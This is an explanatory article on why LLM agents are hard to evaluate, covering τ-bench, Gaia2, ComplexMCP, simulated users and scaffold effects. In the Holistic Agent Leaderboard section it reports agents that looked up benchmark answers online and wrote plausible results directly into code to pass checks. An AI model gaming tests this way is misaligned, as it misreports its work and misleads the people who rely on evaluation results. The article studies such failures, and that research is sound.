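# Why LLM agents are hard to evaluate: testing reasoning, tool use, memory and collaboration together

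## What is an LLM agent, and how is one usually tested?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it stops. On its own, an LLM takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are ordinary software functions that it calls by writing out a function's name and inputs, for instance to search a database, run code or send an email. Coding assistants that edit a company's software and service bots that rebook flights both work this way. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

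### The loop, at an airline's chat desk

Suppose an airline uses an agent to run its customer chat. The fare rules in this example come from the simulated airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), and the customer is fictional. Nobody may change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The agent may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, it may cancel an economy or basic economy ticket only if the customer bought travel insurance and is cancelling for health or weather reasons, which the insurance covers. Before the agent changes anything in the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer.

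The customer bought a basic economy ticket for 240 dollars two weeks ago, with insurance, and flies on Friday. On Monday she mentioned in a chat that her doctor had told her not to fly this week. On Wednesday she opens a new chat and asks to move the flight to next week. The agent should refuse the change, offer a cancellation with a full refund on health grounds, cancel once she agrees, and pass the refund to a second agent that handles payments.

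Each turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Observe. The program around the model assembles a text from the standing instructions, the fare policy, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and any saved notes, and feeds it to the model.
2. Reason. The model works out what to do next. No fare rule applies until it knows what kind of ticket this is and when the customer bought it.
3. Call a tool. The model writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, here a request for the details of her reservation.
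4. Read the result. The program executes the call and adds the reply to the text: basic economy, insured, two weeks old.
5. Update memory. The reply now forms part of the conversation. The agent may also save a note somewhere that outlasts the chat, which is how Monday's remark about the doctor could still be there on Wednesday.
6. Continue or stop. The loop starts again unless the task is finished, the customer has left or the agent has hit a limit. Yao and colleagues allowed 30 actions per task.

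Even this small case takes several turns. The agent has to look up the reservation, find the note, explain the rule, wait for confirmation, cancel, and write the handover to the refund agent. Its actions at each turn affect what it reads at the next.

### Names for the parts

The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the prompt, tools, memory and loop. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the booking database and the customer. The environment's state is its condition at a given moment, which the agent's actions can change. For example, the Friday reservation is no longer active after the agent cancels it. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls, results and actions in order. A grader is the rule, program, person or model that decides whether the run succeeded.

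Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", a trajectory a "transcript" and a scaffold an "agent harness". It also distinguishes between the trajectory and the outcome, a distinction that is very important for grading. An agent may end its trajectory by telling the customer that her flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

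If the grader gives each run a mark $r$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent tries each of $N$ tasks once, its success rate is the average mark:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

An agent that completes 40 of 50 tasks has a success rate of 80%.

### Four abilities in one request

An agent's reasoning covers planning a series of steps and revising the plan as results come in. Mohammadi and colleagues describe planning as picking the right tools in the right order, and reasoning as the decisions the agent makes in context, before or during the work. At the chat desk, the agent has to notice that although one rule forbids changing the ticket, another allows cancelling it.

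Tool use is the ability to complete tasks by calling functions. *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) divides it into five steps: recognising that a call is needed, selecting the function, filling in its inputs from the conversation, executing it and using the result in the reply. An agent can get most of these steps right and still cancel the wrong reservation because it copied one identifier incorrectly.

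Memory lets an agent use information from earlier, whether from ten messages ago or from another day. Short-term memory is mostly the conversation, which the scaffold feeds back to the model at each turn. Long-term memory needs a store that lasts beyond the session. Without one, the agent on Wednesday has no record of the insured customer's reason for cancelling, and unless it asks her, it will probably refuse her request.

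Collaboration means dividing work with other agents, which language models coordinate largely in ordinary language. The refund agent has only the information in the handover message. If the message omits the amount or the original payment method, or if both agents issue the refund, the customer gets the wrong sum even though each agent acted sensibly given the information it had.

### How τ-bench puts an agent to the test

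Researchers usually test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an environment to act in and a grader. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the survey just cited, calls τ-bench the most dominant benchmark for agents that converse with users. Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, published it in June 2024. Its scores are now out of date, but its design is a clear example of an agent benchmark. It simulates two businesses, an airline with 50 tasks and a shop with 115.

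The airline starts as a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot look at it directly. It has 13 tools, six of which change the data, and each tool is a plain Python function, so the same action $a$ in the same database state $s$ always leads to the same new state $s'$ and the same reply $o$:

$$(s, a) \mapsto (s', o)$$

The second ingredient is a written policy, which the agent receives in its prompt. The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, they return an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. They don't enforce others, such as the ban on changing basic economy flights, so a forbidden call goes through if the agent makes it. Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy mattered by deleting it from the prompt. The success rate of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best model, fell by 22 percentage points on the airline tasks but by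 only 4 on the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. A good score on the shop tasks was therefore weak evidence that an agent followed written rules.

A second language model plays the customer. It follows an instruction, hidden from the agent, that gives the customer's name, request, some preferences and often a temperament. It sees the agent's messages but not the tool calls. Unlike the database, the simulated customer has some randomness, so it will phrase the same request differently from one run to the next.

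One airline task shows the pieces working together. The customer, Mia Li, wants the cheapest one-way economy trip from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving no earlier than 11 in the morning. She has three bags and wants to pay with two travel certificates. The GPT-4o agent looked up her profile and offered the two direct flights, at one and six in the morning. She said both were too early, so it searched for connections and found a pair of flights costing 152 and 103 dollars. The policy permits only one certificate per booking, so the agent charged 250 dollars to the larger certificate and the remaining 5 to her credit card. It entered the bags as free because she is a gold member, asked her to confirm, and made the booking.

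The grader looks at almost none of this. It computes

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would have produced, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information that the task requires. Because the two marks multiply, failing either one fails the run. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, where a company that routes requests to many models publishes its own continuous tests, has a harsh example. A customer wanted five business-class reservations downgraded and the total saving reported. The agent made all five changes correctly, then told the customer 14,965 dollars instead of 23,553, and scored zero.

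Checking the database is fast and needs no human judgement, but it works only if each task has exactly one correct ending. Yao and colleagues had to ensure this by hand. They wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory, clarified any wording that allowed more than one ending, and repeated the process. For example, if an instruction didn't say which card the customer preferred, two reasonable runs could leave different databases. For the shop, they ran every task more than 40 times and reviewed the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved.

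GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 paper, succeeded on 61.2% of tasks at the shop and 35.2% at the airline. The paper also introduced a much harder standard, pass^k, which is the chance that all of $k$ runs at a task succeed. On 20 November 2026, the highest airline score in OpenRouter's tests was 80.0%, by GPT-5.1. The two airline figures come from different versions of the tasks and different simulated customers, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of progress.

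### The versions that followed

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk, and only the agent can act on the database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools. When a customer's mobile data fails, the agent can enable roaming on the network side, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the handset, so the agent has to talk them through it. The grader then checks the state of the phone and the service, such as whether the line is connected. Barres and colleagues also generated tasks with a program instead of writing every one by hand. They defined small faults, each with a known fix and a check, and the program combined these into 2,285 tasks, from which they took a balanced sample of 114.

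The third version came out in March 2026, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes two additions and a round of fixes. One addition is a banking domain, where the agent has to search 698 documents for its policy instead of getting it all in the prompt, as the airline agent does. Some of the banking agent's tools appear only in those documents. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, wrote 97 tasks for this domain, which need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The best agent succeeded on 25.5% of them at release, and by May 2026 this had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres.

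The other addition is speech. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers phone in with various accents and background noise, and they interrupt the agent. Sierra reports that voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. The repairs were to the older domains, where some answer keys were wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Including the banking domain, Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) package contains 375 tasks in four domains.

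*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests whether a coding agent can build a customer-service agent. The coding agent gets a company's handbooks, spreadsheets, call recordings and sometimes a simulated client to question. Simulated customers then test the agent it builds. The strongest builder, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, produced agents that passed 23.9% of these conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts.

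τ-bench's original tasks cover less than the Wednesday request does. Each is a single conversation with a single agent, so there is no Monday to remember and no refund agent to brief.

### What a question-and-answer test takes for granted

The older way to test a language model is an exam. Familiar ones are MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tester puts each question to the model once, compares the answer with a key and reports the share that match:

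$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its answer in the key, $f$ is the model, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The formula looks like the success rate above, but treating its value as a measure of the model's ability requires five assumptions, each tied to a part of the formula.

The input $x_i$ is fixed. Every model gets the same words, and nothing a model writes alters the question in front of it.

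The items are independent, so a mistake on question 12 does not make question 13 harder. A tester can therefore add up the marks and use the textbook standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $N$ is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

There is a known right answer $y_i$. Someone settled it before the test began, and comparing it with the model's answer takes no judgement.

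The formula contains $f(x_i)$ once per question, on the assumption that a second attempt would usually give the same answer or that any differences would average out over a long exam.

Here $f$ is the model alone. Everyone uses more or less the same short prompt, so the score can be attributed to the model.

These five assumptions are approximately true for a multiple-choice exam, but none of them holds for agents. Even on an exam, a model's answers shift somewhat with the wording of the prompt.

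## Why do fixed tests fail when the agent changes its surroundings?

An exam assumes that the input is fixed, and this assumption fails first because an agent's actions change what it reads next. Writing out the probability of a run shows how this affects a comparison between two agents.

### A run written as a product

At step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which at the airline includes the contents of the database and what the customer wants. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a tool's reply, and chooses an action $a_t$ based on its history $h_t$, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The environment then moves to a new state. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, describe web agents in much the same terms. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ steps is

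$$P(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid s_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\;P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a_t$ after history $h_t$. The agent contributes only this factor, and the environment contributes the rest. With a single exam question there is one step and one fixed input $x$, so all that varies is $\pi(a \mid x)$.

Two imaginary agents at the chat desk serve an insured customer who asks to cancel. Agent A checks her insurance in 90% of its runs, and agent B in 50%. After checking, A offers the cancellation 80% of the time, while B always does. An agent that doesn't check refuses her request. If the customer accepts 95% of offers, A succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 68\%$ of runs and B in $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.95 = 48\%$. But a fixed test item that described an insured customer and asked what to offer her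 would give A 80% and B 100%. It would wrongly rank B above A because it supplies information that B often fails to collect.

The two agents began with the same customer and database, but after one step they often faced different inputs. Replaying a recorded conversation doesn't help, because it contains the customer's answers to the earlier agent's questions, and a new agent may ask different ones. The evaluator can still compare whole runs that begin from the same state. The expected success rate on a task is then the probability-weighted average of the marks for all the trajectories the agent might produce, $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\, r(\tau)$.

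### What goes wrong at the chat desk

Suppose the agent copies one digit of the reservation number wrongly. The tool returns someone else's booking, which has no insurance, and the agent refuses to cancel. Every step after the first is reasonable given what the agent read, so a grader that marked steps separately would record one error and several good decisions, even though the run failed. The steps in a run also depend on each other, so 50 runs of 20 steps give 50 independent results rather than 1,000. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. An evaluator who counted each step as an independent result would calculate 1.3 and overstate the precision of the score.

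There is often more than one good way to do a task. The agent can learn the customer's reason for cancelling from Monday's note, or it can ask her. A test that compared its tool calls with a fixed list would reject one of these. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) instead records a successful run, extracts its effects, and checks whether other agents produce those effects by any route. There can also be more than one acceptable result. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) includes a request for a bag under 75 dollars that is suitable for a full day's backpacking, which many products would satisfy. It lists the conditions that an acceptable result must meet, 7.6 per task on average, and the agent can choose any result that meets them.

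Some actions cannot be undone. If the agent cancels the wrong reservation, it can at best book a new ticket at the current price, if a seat is left. The grader therefore has to check for damage as well as for the requested change. The evaluator also has to restore the database before the next run so that every run starts from the same state.

Finally, the environment can change while the agent is thinking, which never happens in τ-bench. At a real airline, another passenger might take the last seat on next week's flight, or the airline might cancel Friday's flight, which would entitle the customer to a cancellation even without insurance. The last factor in the formula then becomes $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \Delta_t)$, where $\Delta_t$ is how long the agent took. Financial markets also change while the agent is thinking, and *LiveMACE* (2026) uses live ones to test agents.

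### Gaia2, where the clock keeps running

Many simulated environments do not change between the agent's actions. Even in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending business, time advances only when the agent acts, and new events arrive in a batch each simulated morning, according to *ARE* (2025), which introduced the software platform behind Gaia2. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built at Meta in which events happen even when the agent does not act.

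The environment is a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, calendar, shopping and taxis, and 101 tools. Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios, and adding noise or extra agents to a subset of them produced 320 more. The simulated clock advances while the model generates text. In one task, the agent must message the colleagues its user is meeting today to ask who will order the cab, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The grader compares only the actions that change the state with those in the annotators' solution, so the agent can look things up any number of times. It also checks that the state-changing actions follow any necessary order and meet any deadlines.

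*SCLATE* (2026) describes another scenario, in which the agent puts four items in a shopping cart, creates a calendar event for a party, asks a friend, Kaida, to confirm, and reports back to the user. One simulated second later, Kaida replies that she wants only items under 13 dollars and a party on Saturday. A distracting email from someone else arrives at the same time. To pass, the agent has to remove three items, move the party, check out and report the new total. Only 3 of the 15 combinations of scaffold and model in *SCLATE* passed.

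Froger and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning helped on Execution tasks, which need long sequences of actions, but hurt on Time tasks. They ran 2025 models, so their scores are no longer a guide to what agents can do, but the comparison within one model is still informative.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Execution tasks | Time tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
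| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When the Time tasks were repeated without counting the time the model spent generating text, GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore have solved about a third of these tasks if the environment had paused while it generated text. The scaffold may have caused some of the remaining failures, because it allowed only one tool call at a time and some tasks needed several actions at nearly the same moment.

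Newer models have the same problem. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six video games, including Snake and Tetris, with the game either paused or running during each decision. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that only scores a list of allowed moves, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused, but with the games running it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 against Jev's 13.51. The size of this reversal is weak evidence about airline customer service, where a customer can wait 19 seconds for a reply. But the result does show that a test that pauses while agents decide can rank two agents in the wrong order for work that doesn't pause.

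### Live sites, frozen copies and simulators

Testing agents on the live web is realistic, but nobody can repeat the test. Huang and colleagues graded the same set of ag outputs several times, checking each claim against the current version of the web page the agent had cited. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices, availability and other details on the pages had changed. When they ran three agents afresh 30 days apart, scores showed no systematic decline, and the changes were small compared with the gaps between the agents. Live tests can therefore rank agents that run at about the same time, but scores taken months apart aren't directly comparable.

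Web tasks also expire. *RMSWeb* (2026) started from the 643 tasks of WebVoyager, a popular live-web benchmark, and discarded 55 that could not be fixed by changing their dates. *WebForge* (2026) cites a study in which 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that results can vary even on the same day, depending on the agent's location and temporary changes on a site's servers. Designers can use only questions whose answers don't change, but *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) objects that this excludes tasks that need up-to-date information. Irreversible actions are also hard to test on live sites, since few evaluators will let an agent buy hundreds of real plane tickets.

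Frozen copies of websites let evaluators repeat a test under the same conditions. WebArena, for instance, packages four working websites that an evaluator can run privately and restore after each attempt. But the copies soon go out of date as real sites get new layouts, menus and pop-ups. To measure the effect, Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, modelled on different eras of web design. They kept the content and the 231 goals the same across versions, so that only the redesign could explain a change in score. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the redesigns, and text-based agents became brittle after training on a single version. A good score on one frozen copy is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed after the site changes.

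The third option is a simulator, an environment written for the test, like τ-bench's airline. Its designers control everything in it, including rare events that an evaluator might wait months to see on a live site. But the result depends on how well they modelled the world. If no simulated flight sells out, the evaluator can't learn how the agent handles a sold-out flight.

### ComplexMCP and the abandoned banana

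In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine variety with repeatability. They built seven simulated applications, including a messaging service, a shop, a flight service and a stock-trading app. Agents reach these through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and can choose from more than 300 tools. About half of the tools depend on one another. To send a message, for example, the agent may first have to improve the network connection, find the recipient's identifier and unblock the contact.

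A random seed $\sigma$, which is just a number that starts a random number generator, determines the initial state:

$$s_0 = \text{Sample}(\mathcal{C};\, \text{PRNG}(\sigma))$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is a large store of invented data, such as users, message histories and share prices. Changing the seed gives the same task different users and circumstances, which can be recreated exactly by reusing that seed. The seed also determines which tool calls fail.

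The grader compares the final state with the correct one, item by item. If a task requires $T$ changes, and the agent makes $M$ of them correctly and alters $M_b$ items that it should have left alone, then

$$R_c = \frac{M}{T}, \qquad R_b = \frac{M_b}{T}$$

and the run succeeds only if $R_c = 1$ and $R_b = 0$. An agent that makes all four required changes and one unwanted one has $R_c = 1$ and $R_b = 0.25$, so it fails.

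The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 55.31% of the 47 tasks, although it made 85.79% of the required changes on average. Three human volunteers using the same tools through a terminal succeeded on 93.61%. Li and colleagues found that agents commonly assume nothing has been left over from earlier use. In their example, the shopping cart already holds a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds what the user asked for and checks out without looking at the cart, so the user also pays for the unwanted banana. A test that started every cart empty would have missed this error.

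These models are also from 2025 or earlier. With only 47 tasks, the standard error on the top score is about 7 percentage points, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. Li and colleagues designed every task to have exactly one correct outcome, which makes the grading exact but excludes requests like the one for a backpacking bag.

### When a language model plays the customer

People are harder to simulate than databases. τ-bench uses a language model as the customer, so the environment's factors in the trajectory formula come partly from a second model. Several groups have now replaced the simulated customer with real people and compared the results.

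Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o. They measured the average gap between the agent's success with people and with simulated users:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{LLM}} \right|$$

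where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. For American participants the gap was 15.1 percentage points, and it went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed 39.0%. Some of the first difference is probably an artefact, since five simulated runs determined each task's difficulty and a task can fail five times by bad luck. Luck of that kind is a less convincing explanation for the second, which lies in the middle of the scale.

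The averages also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated users were a worse guide to speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a gap of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

A larger study suggests more clearly that simulated customers are too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through all 165 original τ-bench tasks with a GPT-5.2 agent and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models as the customer, up to 77.8%. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0%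 for people. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while real ones started with something like a request for help with a return, and some got annoyed.

A simulator that lowers the agent's score isn't necessarily more realistic, since an agent can also fail because a simulated customer forgets what she wanted. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which models trained on real users' messages substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance. But when Zhou and colleagues tested four models specialised in imitating people, they attributed the agent's lower scores to the models' poor grasp of their instructions. Prompting isn't a simple remedy either. A prompt based on the study's findings made some features of GPT-5 mini's behaviour more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

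Both studies paid participants to act out a written request. Unlike real customers, the participants were not trying to get their own money back, so the comparison with people is approximate.

Even without human users for comparison, changing the simulated user changes an agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and tried seven models as the user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its score on the airline tasks ranged from 64% to 92%. Much of this variation comes from one simulator, GPT-5.4 mini. Without it, the airline range narrows to 80–92%, which is still at least as wide as the gap between many competing agents.

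Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated users had followed their instructions, and found that they had not in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs. The most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected the success rate, but it made the task easier, saving the agent about one tool call per successful run, and the agent still got full marks. In one successful run, the simulated user said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

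The case for trusting rankings is stronger. In *MIMESIS* (2026), three agents kept the same order under all nine simulated users, though the agents were successive improvements on one training method rather than rival products. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Automatic checks on the simulator cannot yet replace those checks with people. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, and none of four existing methods caught more than six. All four missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, a fault that would corrupt a ranking.

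### What a reset can repair

Much of this difficulty goes away if the evaluator can reset the environment to a known state and vary it with a seed. Agents being compared then start from the same state, and irreversible damage lasts only until the next run. A grader that checks the effects of an agent's actions can accept different paths, and a simulated clock can count an agent's thinking time against it. Gaia2 and ComplexMCP show that this is practical for office and consumer software. This setup works well for comparing two agents on a defined kind of task. The agents may still see different inputs, but those differences result from their own choices, so the test should count them.

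Two agents given the same seed start from the same state, though one may still face a harder test. If the seed makes the third tool call fail, that call might be a harmless lookup for one agent and the refund for another. The evaluator therefore still needs many seeds and runs. New seeds also vary only what the designers thought to vary. A thousand seeds for the airline will produce a thousand sets of passengers, but the fare rules and the over-polite customer playing them will stay the same.

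Resetting the environment also erases the effects of the agent's earlier actions. An agent that has worked at a chat desk for six months works with a database full of its own bookings, refunds, notes and mistakes. If the evaluator restores the database before every run, the test can't measure how well the agent copes with that history.

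## Does a score measure the model or the set-up around it?

In the exam formula, $f$ stands for the model alone. But an agent's model can act only inside a set-up, so its success rate depends on both the model $m$ and the set-up $c$, and is better written as $s(m, c)$. Even if the environment is reset before each run, evaluators still have to choose $c$.

### What the evaluator has to choose

Scaffolds differ in how much of the earlier trajectory the model sees at each turn and how they present the same environment. One might show the model a screenshot of a web page, while another shows it a list of the page's buttons and links. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model writes to itself before it acts. The evaluator also limits time, money, the number of actions and the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and providers charge for.

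Evaluators also choose what information an agent can access. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested agents on SWE-bench Pro's programming tasks with and without access to the projects' later history and the open internet, where an agent could find the published fix. Without that access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two models grew from 12 points to 19.

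The computer an agent runs on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system had stopped any run that exceeded the recommendation even for a moment, while the official leaderboard's system tolerated brief overruns. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold at six levels of resources, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points between strict enforcement and no limit.

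Only part of that rise came from preventing crashes. Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large software packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, so a tight limit favours them.

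The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software projects. Increasing the memory fivefold raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups match. The advice seems sensible, though the exact threshold may not apply to other models because Anthropic tested mainly its own.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

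Comparisons across scaffolds used to be rare. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They found that earlier work had run only two of these benchmarks with the same scaffold on four or more of their chosen models. They built common software to run all nine benchmarks, tested nine models with various scaffolds, and recorded 21,730 runs for about $40,000 in total.

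The paper's best-known finding, as stated in its abstract, is that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The detailed result is weaker. Across 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, accuracy was equal or lower at the higher effort setting in 21. If effort made no difference, we would expect about 18 such results, plus some for ties, with a standard deviation of 3. This is good evidence that more reasoning did not reliably help these 2025 models, but weak evidence that it hurt them. "High" effort for the Claude models also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

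The scaffold had clearer effects. On Online Mind2Web, a test on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also built a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with specialised ones. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. The general-purpose one was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

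Ranking agents by accuracy alone leaves out cost, which can vary widely. Testing GPT-5 with SeeAct on Online Mind2Web cost $171, while testing Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against cost and drew a frontier showing the best accuracy available at each cost, including what could be achieved by splitting tasks randomly between agents. For example, if one agent succeeds on 40% of tasks at $1 each and another on 60% at $5 each, sending half the tasks to each gives 50% accuracy at an average of $3 per task. A third agent that succeeds on 48% of tasks at $3 each is therefore below the frontier.

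The most expensive model tested was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. But prices change quickly (the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release), so a frontier based on dollars goes out of date. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when the frontier was based on dollars, and in three when it was based on tokens.

Kapoor and colleagues then inspected the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search trajectories for specified behaviour, and checked a sample of what it flagged by hand. Several of the problems lay in the set-up:

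- A scaffold from τ-bench's official code included real test tasks among its worked examples. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.
- AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, told agents to return a blank if they could not find an answer. The scaffold told them to return an answer and mark a field "false". Some models returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which counted as a wrong answer.
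- In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle need not have caused the failure.

The logs also showed behaviour that could not be seen in the scores. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the checks. In the simulated airline tasks, some agents charged the wrong credit card and lost no more marks than if they had given up.

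Kapoor and colleagues also could not be certain that the model itself stayed the same. They found that some providers replaced a model without notice while keeping its name, and that services that route requests between providers could supply a compressed version of it.

### ARC-AGI-3: 70% or 100%

ARC-AGI-3, run by the organisation ARC Prize, is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% using ARC Prize's standard scaffold.

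OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the standard scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them, as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

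When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with the standard scaffold and with an adapted one that has these two features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
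| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard scaffold and almost none with the adapted one. An evaluator who used only one scaffold would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about effort. The adapted scaffold cost less at every effort level, so matching the two on cost would not close the gap between them.

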